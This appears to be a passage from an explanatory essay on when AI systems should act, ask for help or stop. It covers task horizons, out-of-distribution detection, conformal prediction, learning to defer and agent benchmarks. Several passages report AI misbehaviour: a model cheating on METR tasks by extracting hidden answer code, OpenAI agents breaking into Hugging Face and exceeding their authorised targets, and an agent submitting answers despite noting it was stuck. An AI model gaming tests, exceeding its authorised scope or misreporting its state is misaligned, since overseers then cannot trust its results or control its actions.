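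For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80 per cent horizon at about 4 hours. The 50 per cent horizon is at least 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable. Suppose that it is exactly 16. If *H* is the 50 per cent horizon and *t* the length of a task, a logistic curve in the logarithm of length makes the odds of success

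(*H*/*t*)^β,

where β measures how steeply success falls with length. At 80 per cent the odds are 4 to 1, so (16/4)^β = 4 and β is 1. The odds for any task are then 16 hours divided by its length. A success rate of 99 per cent needs odds of 99 to 1, which gives a task of about 10 minutes, and 99.9 per cent gives about one minute. If the true 50 per cent horizon is longer than 16 hours, the curve is flatter and both of these lengths are shorter still.

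This is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

A 50 per cent success rate can be very useful if somebody checks the work. Suppose a job takes a programmer 16 hours and checking the model's version takes half an hour. If she has an even chance of having to do the job herself, she spends an average of 0.5 + 0.5 × 16, or 8.5 hours, and saves almost half her time. If nobody checks, half the jobs go out wrong. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* considers the 80 per cent horizon more useful for deciding what to hand over without review, but even 80 per cent is low for unattended work. A hospital playbook with that success rate would mishandle one alert in five, and five independent jobs would have only a 33 per cent chance of all succeeding.

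Retrying a failed task may not help. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, around the length at which GPT-5 succeeds half the time, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An operator who could identify the first group beforehand could safely hand over those tasks. More recent models are also inconsistent. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure for a test on real spreadsheets and reports, in which GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If all the questions were equally hard and the attempts independent, a single attempt would be correct about 91 per cent of the time.

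The gap between the horizons may be more of a delay than a barrier. METR finds very similar trends at 50 and 80 per cent success rates and expects the same at higher rates. If horizons double every four months, a 99 per cent horizon of 10 minutes would reach 4 hours in about a year and a half.

That forecast, though, applies to tasks like METR's, which are self-contained, well specified and scorable by software. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. Software scoring can also miss whether a model cheated. METR (2026) reported that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

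Naam compares METR's benchmark with tasks inside AI companies. He estimates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's trend are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Much of the difference may arise because METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam says a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Even after a full tenfold correction, the estimates based on METR's trend would still be three or four times as long.

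METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, in a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to the article, reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. Both conditions are common in open environments, which makes it harder to train models to act in them.

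### Gigerenzer's predictions

In Fractal's *Human decision making in the time of growing automation*, an interview about his 2022 book, Gigerenzer used his stable-world principle to predict that there would be no Level 5 cars. The prediction still holds, since even Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4.

Gigerenzer also said that Level 4 cars need a stable environment and more predictable people. In his book, as quoted in a hostile review on the blog Performative Bafflement, he expected cities to redesign their roads for such cars, for example with wired highways that exclude human drivers. So far that has turned out wrong, since Waymo's cars share ordinary roads with human drivers. The review exaggerates in claiming that Gigerenzer ruled out self-driving cars altogether, since the passage it quotes rules out only Level 5. The freeway ban is also the kind of problem he would have expected.

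His claim about simple rules is partly right. He told Fractal there was no evidence that complex models beat simple rules under uncertainty, and in Kanebridge News' *A Psychologist Explains How AI and Algorithms Are Changing Our Lives* he advised people not to use complex algorithms when predicting a virus. The failure of Google Flu Trends supports him, but the neural network forecast better at three and four weeks, so the general claim is too strong.

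The reasoning behind it is sounder. The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for a method of choosing investments, but split his own retirement money equally among the assets he was considering. For 50 assets, his method needs estimates of 50 average returns, 50 variances and 1,225 covariances, all from past data, while an equal split needs none. With little data, or data from before a change, the errors in those 1,325 estimates can outweigh the method's gains. This is a good argument against fitting a complicated model to too little relevant data, but it doesn't show that complex models must do worse whenever the world is uncertain. A simple rule also doesn't adapt to novelty, so an equal split would keep a fiftieth of the money in a company whose auditors had just resigned.

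Gigerenzer also told Fractal that more computing power makes algorithms faster but not smarter. He said a child can recognise school buses after seeing only a few, while a deep network needs thousands of pictures. Astra's results are evidence against this, at least for learning the rules of a game. Astra had a huge amount of training beforehand, but the people it outplayed also had years of experience with objects and games.

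The principle can be tested only if one judges whether a situation is stable before seeing how well AI handles it. Otherwise, a task could count as stable because AI turned out to be good at it, and no result could contradict the principle. The programme notes for El Podcast's *Why AI Still Loses to Humans* say that AI works in chess and translation, but translation is much less closed than chess because people say new things every day and coin new words. If one judges stability beforehand, the principle is a useful warning about programs fitted to past data but a poor guide to what a general-purpose model can work out.

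On the other half of the principle, Performative Bafflement fairly argues that an algorithm should be compared with unaided people rather than with perfection. Uncertainty makes prediction harder for people too, so an algorithm's poor forecasts of reoffending, for instance, are no evidence that a judge forecasts it better.

### Reasoning, information and mandate

A system can mishandle a novel situation because it can't work out what to do with the information it has, because it lacks information, or because nobody has given it the authority to make the decision (a *mandate*). Making models more capable helps much more with some of these problems than with others.

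Several of Waymo's failures happened because the cars could not reason. The car that lost sight of a police officer behind traffic had seen everything it needed moments earlier, and the car that drove into a flood had already detected the water. More capable systems should avoid many of these failures. ARC-AGI-3 is evidence that they can, although a car has less time to reason than a system taking that benchmark and needs a much higher success rate.

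Lack of information is different, as with the hospital engineer whose emergency copy left the same trail as a theft. Suppose that half of the events with such a trail are thefts. Isolating the server costs 100 if the copy is legitimate and nothing if it is a theft, while letting the copy continue costs 300 if it is a theft and nothing otherwise. Isolating then has an expected loss of 50, and continuing has one of 150. In general, a system that observes *o* can't get its expected loss below

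min over *a* of Σ *P*(*s* | *o*) *L*(*s*, *a*),

where the sum runs over the situations *s* that are possible given *o*. Here the minimum is 50, however well the system reasons, because both situations give it the same input. A phone call to the manager would reduce the loss to almost nothing.

A better model could still help by spotting a clue in the records that the hospital's designers overlooked, in which case the two trails weren't identical, or by thinking to ask the manager. But it needs a way to reach her, and she has to answer before the disks fail. The games provide no evidence about whether a model can get information it wasn't given, since ARC Prize says its standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each one.

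Now suppose the model has heard the phone call and knows the copy is genuine. Someone still has to decide whether to send patient records to a company the hospital has never used. This means weighing the patients' privacy against the risk of losing their records, and the hospital has to answer to the patients for the choice. The model might give excellent advice, perhaps better than the manager's own judgement, but being right about the likely consequences doesn't give it the authority to choose between them. Similarly, reasoning can't settle how much danger road workers should accept for the benefit of a Waymo car's passengers.

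A model can at least keep within its mandate. OpenAI built a test of this after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and that Astra never did. These are the company's own figures. Progress may not be steady. Live Science reports that OpenAI abandoned the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, and Reuters reports that this version did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

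People may have reason to give a more capable model more authority. The hospital might let a model isolate servers on its own once it has made the right choice many times under supervision. By the rule of three, that record would have to be long, and it would be evidence only about the kinds of event the model had already handled.

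## Recognising that a situation is outside the specification

*Escalation* means passing a decision to an authority with more information, more skill or a wider mandate. A porter could have told the hospital robot what to do about the guide dog, but the robot had calculated a 97 per cent probability that the dog was a trolley, so nothing prompted it to request help. If the machine has to start the escalation, the process works only when the machine detects that the situation is outside its specification.

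Some situations outside the specification are easy to recognise. A car can check the stated conditions of its operational design domain during the trip, such as whether it is inside the mapped area and whether it is snowing. If a check fails, or the sensor behind it stops working, the car can stop or call for help. Engineers can test each check separately, and they can choose the response in advance because a failed check shows which condition is not met.

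The list covers only conditions that somebody thought of and the car can measure, so it can miss a flooded road or a coned-off lane.

To catch cases that no condition covers, a system needs a detector that compares the whole input with its training inputs. Researchers call an input *out-of-distribution* if it comes from a different source than the training data. In *open-set recognition*, the system must pick out inputs from unknown classes and sort the rest into the known ones.

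### Scoring unfamiliarity

Most detectors compute a score *S*(*x*) for how unfamiliar an input *x* is and compare it with a threshold τ. *Enhancing Trustworthiness in ML-Based Network Intrusion Detection with Uncertainty Quantification* (Talpini, Sartori and Savi, 2023) defines the rule as using the classifier's answer if *S*(*x*) is below τ and reporting "unknown" if it is above. Detectors differ mainly in how they compute the score.

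The simplest score is one minus the classifier's top probability, which Zhu and colleagues describe as the field's baseline. It flags an object that might equally well be a trolley or a person, because neither class gets much more than half the probability, but it misses the dog, because the classifier had to choose among three classes and still gave one of them 97 per cent. *Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization* (Cruz, Coleman and colleagues, 2017) describes a common way of computing probabilities that makes this problem worse. The probability rises with distance from the boundary between classes, so an input far beyond all the training data can get nearly 100 per cent.

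The *energy score* uses the classifier's raw scores *z*(*c*) before softmax turns them into probabilities:

*E*(*x*) = −*T* ln Σ exp(*z*(*c*)/*T*),

where the sum runs over the classes and *T* is a constant, usually 1. High energy suggests an unfamiliar input. The real trolley's scores of 4, 0 and −0.5 give an energy of −4.0. The dog's scores were each 10 lower, which gives 6.0. Softmax cancelled that difference of 10, but the energy score keeps it, and engineers can calculate it for an existing classifier without retraining. It fails when a strange input raises the scores. Doubling every measurement gave scores of 8, 0 and −1, for an energy of −8.0, so the detector would treat that input as even more familiar than a real trolley.

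Distance scores instead measure how far an input lies from the training data. The *Mahalanobis distance* of a list of measurements *z* from the training average *m* is

*d*(*z*) = √((*z* − *m*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *m*)),

where Σ is now the covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together. Suppose trolleys average 1.15 metres long and 0.6 metres wide, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.05 metres, and that longer trolleys are usually wider, with a correlation of 0.9. A trolley 1.25 metres long and 0.65 wide has a distance of 1.0. An object 1.25 metres long and 0.55 wide has a distance of 4.5, although each of its measurements is equally ordinary. A checklist with separate limits for length and width would let both through.

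This distance suits data that form a single oval cloud. For other shapes, a detector can use the distance to the nearest training examples. Both methods usually measure distance between features that a neural network has computed from the inputs. Talpini and colleagues warn of *feature collapse*, in which the network gives an unfamiliar input almost the same features as a familiar one. The distance is then small even if the original inputs were very different.

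Another approach is to train several models and measure how much they disagree. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 99 per cent to "trolley" and 1 per cent to "person", and another does the reverse. Their average is 50–50, which has an entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of 1 bit, while each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.08 bits. The difference, 0.92 bits, measures their disagreement. If both models had predicted 50–50 because the object was ambiguous, the difference would be zero. Disagreement is therefore a better sign of missing knowledge than uncertainty alone. But if the models are trained on the same data and it contains no dogs, they may all classify a dog as a trolley.

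### Choosing the threshold

Suppose familiar encounters have unfamiliarity scores that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and novel encounters follow the same curve shifted up to a mean of 2. The robot has 10,000 encounters a day, of which 20 are novel.

| Threshold | Familiar cases flagged | Needless alarms a day | Novel cases caught | Novel cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
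| 1.28 | 10% | 998 | 15 | 5 |
| 1.64 | 5% | 499 | 13 | 7 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 100 | 7 | 13 |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 10 | 3 | 17 |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the hospital needs a score that separates the two groups better.

The usual measure of separation is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen novel case scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has one of 0.5. The detector in the table has a high AUROC of 0.92, but it misses most novel cases if the hospital can tolerate only 100 needless alarms a day.

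The hospital can fill in the needless alarms from its log of familiar encounters. It can't fill in the last two columns because they depend on how novel cases score, and it has no sample of those cases.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that provides a guarantee for a classifier's answers, even if the classifier is poor. Suppose the robot's makers keep 99 labelled encounters out of the training data.

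1. For each one, they calculate one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class.
2. They sort the 99 results and take the 95th smallest as a cut-off, *q*.
3. In a new encounter, the robot lists every class for which one minus the probability is at most *q*.

The list includes the correct class with a probability of at least 95 per cent. If the new encounter and the other 99 all arose in the same way, the new encounter's result for its correct class is equally likely to take any place in the order of all 100 results, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 95. With *n* earlier encounters and an acceptable error rate α, the cut-off is the result in place (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A poor classifier produces longer lists, and the robot could ask for help whenever its list doesn't contain exactly one class.

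The guarantee requires the past and new cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally probable. Independent draws from an unchanging source meet this condition, but it fails when a dog first appears in a hospital where the robot has encountered only people, trolleys and walls. "Dog" isn't one of the robot's classes, so no list can include it. If the robot gave "trolley" a probability of 97 per cent and the other two classes 2 and 1 per cent, it would probably list only "trolley" and carry on.

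The 95 per cent is also an average over all encounters. If a tenth of them happen at night, the guarantee allows the list to be right every time by day and only half the time at night.

The makers can apply the same procedure to an unfamiliarity score instead of the class probabilities. The procedure then guarantees that at most 5 per cent of familiar encounters raise an alarm, but it gives no guarantee about the share of novel encounters that do.

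### Results on network traffic

Network security offers a practical test, because researchers can leave some kinds of attack out of the training data and see whether a detector flags them. Corsini and Yang (2023), in *Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?*, trained a small neural network on ordinary traffic and three kinds of attack from the public dataset IDS2018. They added six standard detectors, with thresholds set to reject about 5 per cent of familiar traffic. The table gives the percentage of each of several unseen attacks that three of the detectors caught in one experiment.

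| Unseen attack | Top probability | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 0 | 0.1 | 97 |
| SSH password guessing | 50 | 48 | 100 |
| HTTP denial of service | 9 | 100 | 1 |
| UDP flood | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| All unseen attacks | 34 | 21 | 84 |

The nearest-neighbour detector performed best overall but missed almost all of the HTTP attack, which the Mahalanobis detector caught completely. The top-probability detector also caught none of the botnet traffic in a second experiment that used different training attacks.

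Because the detectors missed different attacks, Corsini and Yang combined them. They applied all six to two versions of the network and flagged anything that at least one of the 12 pairings flagged. This caught between 93 and 99 per cent of unseen attacks in three experiments, but false alarms on ordinary traffic rose from 5 per cent to as much as 36 per cent. Three well-chosen detectors together caught between 92 and 97 per cent, with about half as many false alarms.

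These results probably overstate how well the detectors recognise unseen attacks. Some of those attacks came from a second dataset, recorded on another network, and the detectors also rejected more than 70 per cent of that network's ordinary traffic. They had correctly detected a different network, but that is of little use for finding attacks. Corsini and Yang also excluded infiltration attacks from the evaluation because neither the classifier nor the detectors handled them well.

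The best method also depends on what is missing from the training data. Talpini and colleagues compared detectors on traffic from a test network of connected devices. When they left three kinds of attack out of the training data, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.76, barely better than the 0.75 of an ordinary neural network. Disagreement among the decision trees of a *random forest* reached 0.90, and a statistical model built for network traffic reached 0.94. When they left out eight kinds, the statistical model's performance dropped and the random forest was among the best three methods.

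Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, trained a network to place ordinary traffic close to a central point and known attacks as far from it as possible. The network treats anything far from the centre as suspicious. They used Lycos2017, a dataset of about 1.8 million connections, and held out Heartbleed attacks, which read secrets from a server's memory, and SQL injection attacks, which insert database commands into a website's input.

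| Method | AUROC, known attacks | AUROC, Heartbleed | AUROC, SQL injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkie and colleagues' method | 0.9999 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.9996 | 0.072 | 0.996 |
| DUAD, an anomaly detector | 0.935 | 0.987 | 0.884 |

The ordinary classifier was nearly perfect on known attacks, but about 93 per cent of the time it rated a random harmless connection as more suspicious than a Heartbleed one. No threshold can make this score useful for detecting Heartbleed, because a threshold low enough to catch it would also flag almost everything else.

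When set to catch 95 per cent of each held-out attack, the new method had false-alarm rates of 0.7 per cent for Heartbleed and 0.3 per cent for SQL injection. A security team couldn't set the threshold that way for a real unseen attack, because it would need examples of the attack. Even a rate of 0.5 per cent would mean about 5,000 false alarms a day on a network with a million daily events.

An extended version of the method also separates unknown kinds of traffic from all known kinds, including known attacks. Its AUROC on this harder task was 0.974, compared with 0.801 for the best alternative. However, two held-out attacks are a small sample of what intruders might invent, and Wilkie and colleagues have not tested the method against anyone trying to evade it.

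A test with few unknown inputs can also hide how a system handles them. Cruz and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with one designed to reject unfamiliar inputs, using network data from 1999. With a threshold on each, both were right 91.5 per cent of the time, mainly because over 95 per cent of the test cases were of known kinds. When the researchers gave the unknown cases just 7 per cent of the weight, the second classifier scored higher.

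### Asking a language model how sure it is

A user can ask a language model for the probability that its answer is right. The model is *calibrated* if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that, for example, about 80 per cent of the answers it gives an 80 per cent probability are correct.

Calibration alone is not enough to decide which tasks to escalate. GPT-5 always completed, sometimes completed and always failed roughly equal shares of the METR tasks. If it completed the mixed tasks half the time, answering "50 per cent" before every task would be calibrated but would not show which tasks to hand to a person. Answers of 100, 50 and 0 per cent for the three groups would also be calibrated, and would show which tasks to hand over. A test of self-assessment therefore has to measure whether confidence is higher on the tasks that the model gets right.

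It also has to include unfamiliar tasks. A model may give reliable probabilities for programming problems like those in its training and poor ones for a company's internal software, for the same reason that a conformal guarantee fails when new cases differ from those used for calibration.

Training can make a model less likely to express uncertainty. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", even a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer loses *c* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the probability of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 50 per cent for a penalty of one point and 90 per cent for nine. Zhu and colleagues argue that a chatbot should decline to answer when it lacks the relevant knowledge, especially on medical and legal questions, where wrong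 information can do serious harm.

### The limit on what a detector can learn

Better detectors can't remove the problem entirely. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues proved several theorems on when a detector trained only on familiar data can learn to recognise unfamiliar data. They extended the work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call detection *learnable* if a single training method gets as close as desired to the best achievable error as the training data grow, whatever the familiar and unfamiliar inputs are. The amount of data needed must not depend on what those inputs are.

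A system cannot learn to detect unfamiliar inputs without some restriction on what those inputs can be. One obstacle is overlap, where a familiar and an unfamiliar source can produce the same input, as with the hospital engineer's copy and a theft. The best response depends on how often each source produces that input, and familiar data contain no information about the unfamiliar source.

Ruling out overlap is not always enough. Suppose the robot's log contains trolleys 1.10 and 1.12 metres long but nothing in between. In one possible hospital, 1.11 metres is the length of a trolley that the robot hasn't met yet. In another, it is the length of a new kind of stretcher, and no trolley has that length. The log can be identical in both, so a detector that relies on it will misjudge a 1.11-metre object in one of them. A longer log may fill this gap but will leave narrower ones. Fang and colleagues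 show that for standard neural networks, the absence of overlap is enough only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthened this result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They allowed the amount of training data to depend on the case and put no limit on the kind of detector, but the absence of overlap alone still did not make detection learnable.

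The theorems don't rule out detectors that rely on an assumption about unfamiliar inputs. Suppose every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance from every familiar one. Garov and Chaudhuri's method then accepts an input only if the data rule out its being unfamiliar. If that distance is 0.1 metres and the robot's logged trolleys cover every length from 0.9 to 1.4 metres, anything between 0.8 and 1.5 metres long must be a trolley, and the robot rejects everything else. If the assumption is true, the robot never accepts an unfamiliar object, and its false alarms become rarer as the log grows. But if a dog can be 1.2 metres long, the assumption is false and the robot will accept the dog as a trolley. The robot needs another measurement because length alone can't distinguish dogs from trolleys.

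Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is learnable without a minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, if the two do not overlap and the probability density of either one varies smoothly enough. This may help explain why detectors often work on standard tests, where the unfamiliar images tend to differ greatly from the familiar ones. Fang and colleagues conclude that different settings need different detectors.

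The theorems assume that a detector has no examples of unfamiliar data. Engineers can provide some, but Zhu and colleagues report that this often makes it harder to detect mistakes on the known classes. An intruder can choose an attack that resembles ordinary traffic, so it is less safe to assume that unfamiliar data lies far from familiar data in network defence than in a hospital corridor.

### Confident errors and outside monitors

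A system that requests help only when its unfamiliarity score passes a threshold will treat a novel case with a low score as familiar, without alerting the person who could have corrected it. A day without requests may therefore mean that nothing unusual happened, or that the system scored every unusual case as familiar.

A classifier's most confident answers are not always its most accurate. Talpini and colleagues discarded a growing share of their classifiers' answers, starting with the least certain, and measured the accuracy of the rest. Accuracy kept rising for the random forest and for the networks that averaged over many possible settings. For ordinary neural networks, it rose at first and then fell, because some of the answers they were most certain about were wrong.

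A monitor outside the system can catch some of these errors if it uses different information, as a chest-height scanner would with the plank.

Some monitors don't need to recognise the situation. A ward's stock system records when medicines are due and can alert a nurse if they haven't arrived. The alert would reveal a problem with the robot waiting beside a collapsed patient, even though the robot had classified the patient correctly and logged no error. Corsini and Yang similarly suggest tracking how the number of alerts from detectors changes over time. A sudden rise can show that a network has changed even if no single alert is convincing.

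The hospital can also have a person review a random sample of the decisions the robot was confident about. If the reviewer finds no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the error rate for such decisions. The reviewer would need video, because the scans don't show the plank.

Reviews and late-delivery alerts work only after the robot has acted. They can lead the hospital to correct the routine or add a sensor, but only a monitor that responds before the robot moves can keep it from hitting the plank the first time.

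## Deciding whether to act, ask or stop

A system that has detected something unfamiliar must then act on its best guess, escalate the decision, or stop. Each option has drawbacks, and comparing those of acting and asking gives a simple rule.

### When a question is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that the machine's own decision is wrong, and *L* the loss from a wrong decision. If it acts, its expected loss is *p*·*L*. If it asks, it takes up somebody's time, at a cost *c*, and postpones the action, at a cost *d*. The authority may also be wrong, with probability *q*. The machine should therefore ask when

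*p*·*L* > *c* + *d* + *q*·*L*, or equivalently *p* > *q* + (*c* + *d*)/*L*.

Suppose a wrong decision carries a loss of 100, a question a loss of 1 and the delay a loss of 0.5, and the authority is wrong 1 per cent of the time. The expected loss from asking is 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, so the machine should ask when *p* is above 2.5 per cent. If the loss from delay is 10, the threshold rises to 12 per cent. A machine that is 5 per cent likely to be wrong should then ask in the first case and act in the second.

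Higher stakes lower the threshold for asking, but never below *q*, the person's error rate. With a loss of 10,000 and the original delay, the threshold is 1.015 per cent. If the machine is wrong less often than the person, asking makes the decision worse, however much is at stake.

The rule comes from C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied pattern-recognition programs with a *reject option*, which let them decline to classify an input. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes Chow's rule with a loss of 1 for an error and *c* for a rejection, so that the program should reject when its top probability is 1 − *c* or lower. This is the same rule with *L* = 1 and with *c* covering the whole loss from asking, including delay and the authority's mistakes.

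When some mistakes are worse than others, the machine should compare the expected loss from asking with that from its best available action. For the hospital playbook that couldn't distinguish an emergency copy from a theft, the best action was to isolate the server, with an expected loss of 50. Phoning the manager was worthwhile if the expected loss from the call, the wait and the risk of a wrong answer totalled less than 50.

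In a novel situation, however, *p* is unreliable. Chow assumed that the program knows the true probabilities. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) warn that his rule is not appropriate when a program estimates those probabilities from data. The hospital robot gave "trolley" a probability of 97 per cent for both a real trolley and a guide dog, so *p* was 3 per cent each time. With a threshold of 2.5 per cent, the robot would ask about the dog but also about every trolley given the same probability, and with a threshold of 12 per cent it would ask about neither.

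Hendrickx and colleagues recommend setting the threshold from error rates measured on test cases, but those rates cover only the kinds of case tested. They also distinguish *ambiguity rejection*, for inputs that the program can't reliably assign to an answer, from *novelty rejection*, for inputs unlike anything in its training data. Chow's rule addresses ambiguity. A machine can also ask whenever a separate novelty detector flags an input, whatever the value of *p*, but it then depends on the detector. The other numbers may also be wrong, because nobody estimated the harm from startling a dog.

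*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a language model that can hand a task to a stronger model. As it works, the first model updates its estimate of its chance of success, and it hands the task over when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. In simulations, this method failed when the estimates were badly calibrated. The paper leaves open whether current models' signals are calibrated well enough.

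An agent may also be able to find the answer without asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers an agent that lacks a fact and can search old records for it. Once the agent has done all the work that doesn't depend on the fact, its best policy is to decide whether to search again or ask based on how many searches have failed. If several agents are waiting for the same person, each agent's question raises *d* for the other agents.

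### Learning when the authority does better

The rule uses the same value of *q* for every case, but people are better at some cases than others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and does badly on melanomas without pigment. A model that defers based only on its own confidence would pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide even though its confidence is low.

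Madras and colleagues call their alternative *learning to defer*. They train the model to minimise the combined errors of the model and the doctor, so it learns to hand over cases where the doctor is likely to do better. The doctor may have information that the model lacks, such as the results of further tests. A reject option with a fixed penalty is the special case in which the doctor's expected loss is the same for every patient.

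Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, turned this into a small change to an ordinary classifier. The network gets one extra output, "defer", and each training example consists of an input, the correct answer and the expert's answer. The loss for an example is

−log *P*(correct class) − log *P*(defer) if the expert was right, and

−log *P*(correct class) if the expert was wrong.

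Let *e* be the probability that the expert is right about a given input. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the output for each class approaches its true probability divided by 1 + *e*, and the output for "defer" approaches *e*/(1 + *e*). The divisor is the same for all outputs, so "defer" is highest when the expert is more likely to be right than the classifier's best guess. Suppose an object has a 70 per cent chance of being a trolley, and porters are right about such objects 90 per cent of the time. The outputs are 0.7/1.9 = 0.37 for "trolley" and 0.9/1.9 = 0.47 for "defer", so the robot asks. If porters were right only 60 per cent of the time, the outputs would be 0.44 and 0.38, and the robot would act.

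This version omits the penalty for asking, but one can add it. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the loss from deferring as a multiple of the expert's error plus a fixed amount, which correspond to *q*·*L* and *c*.

Training both parts together also lets a simple classifier specialise. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases that no single straight line can classify. If the expert handles one group perfectly, the classifier's line can be fitted to the other group alone.

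None of this teaches the machine what to do with a novel case. Mozannar and Sontag assume that the training examples are independent draws from one distribution. If the robot's log contains no dogs, it contains no evidence about how well the robot or the porters deal with them. The network still produces a number for "defer" when a dog appears, but it computes that number from what it learned about people, trolleys and walls.

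The robot's makers can still tell it to leave every unfamiliar object to a porter, but they are assuming that the porter will do better. That is reasonable if the object is a dog, because porters know about dogs from outside the hospital. It is less clear that an analyst will do better than a program on a kind of network attack that neither has seen.

### KnowNo

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) built KnowNo, a system that uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. A language model reads a description of the scene and an instruction, then proposes several possible next steps. The software adds another option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and the conformal method uses 400 earlier examples to decide which options to keep. The robot carries out the remaining option if there is only one, but asks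 a person to choose if there are several. For example, if a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter, it can ask which bowl the person means.

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which the researchers had described to the model. The target success rate was 75 per cent. With KnowNo, the robot completed 74 per cent of the tasks, compared with 38 per cent when it never asked for help, but it needed help at least once in 92 per cent of trials. In a kitchen, a mobile robot using KnowNo completed 76 per cent of its tasks and asked for help in 67 per cent of them. Without help, it completed 51 per cent. A simpler way of choosing the list of possible actions did about as well in the kitchen, but the robot asked for help in 81 per cent of tasks.

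The researchers made the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so these rates don't show how often a household robot would need help. The guarantee requires the usual condition that new cases arise in the same way as the earlier ones. It also requires the description to include the relevant objects and the person to answer correctly. If the description doesn't mention that the plastic bowl is cracked, the model may list only that bowl, in which case the robot won't ask.

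### Do current AI agents ask at the right moments?

Language models have improved greatly since 2023, but in two tests from 2026 they were still poor at deciding when to ask. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and made three to five necessary facts in each one missing, vague or contradictory. One database task is to find the number of "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The agent can question a simulated colleague, who supplies a fact only when asked about it.

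The results for the database tasks are below. Success means that at least one of three attempts was correct.

| Model | Success with all the facts | Success when it had to ask | Missing facts it asked about | Share of its questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |

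On the programming tasks, the best success rate when the agent had to ask was only about 10 per cent. Success rates are low partly because an agent has to find every missing fact to pass. If it has an independent 61 per cent chance of finding each one, it will find all four in a task only 14 per cent of the time. The share of missing facts that a model finds is therefore a better measure of how well it recognises what it doesn't know, and this share varies a lot between models.

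The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong assumptions without noticing a gap. In 45 per cent of one class of failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Detecting a gap therefore helps only if the agent acts on it.

Trinh and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model to ask better questions. The model gained 0.3 points for each relevant question, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and earned a final reward based on the share of gaps it had found. After training, it found more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its performance on programming tasks, and vice versa, so it had learned something more general than a list of typical gaps. But this scoring works only where people have planted the gaps and recorded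 the answers.

An agent may also have every fact it needs but lack permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests this with 156 short scenarios. In one, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files. The agent can reasonably move a file to the bin, where the user can recover it for 30 days, but it should ask before deleting the file permanently. Making an action irreversible caused models to go ahead less often, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model.

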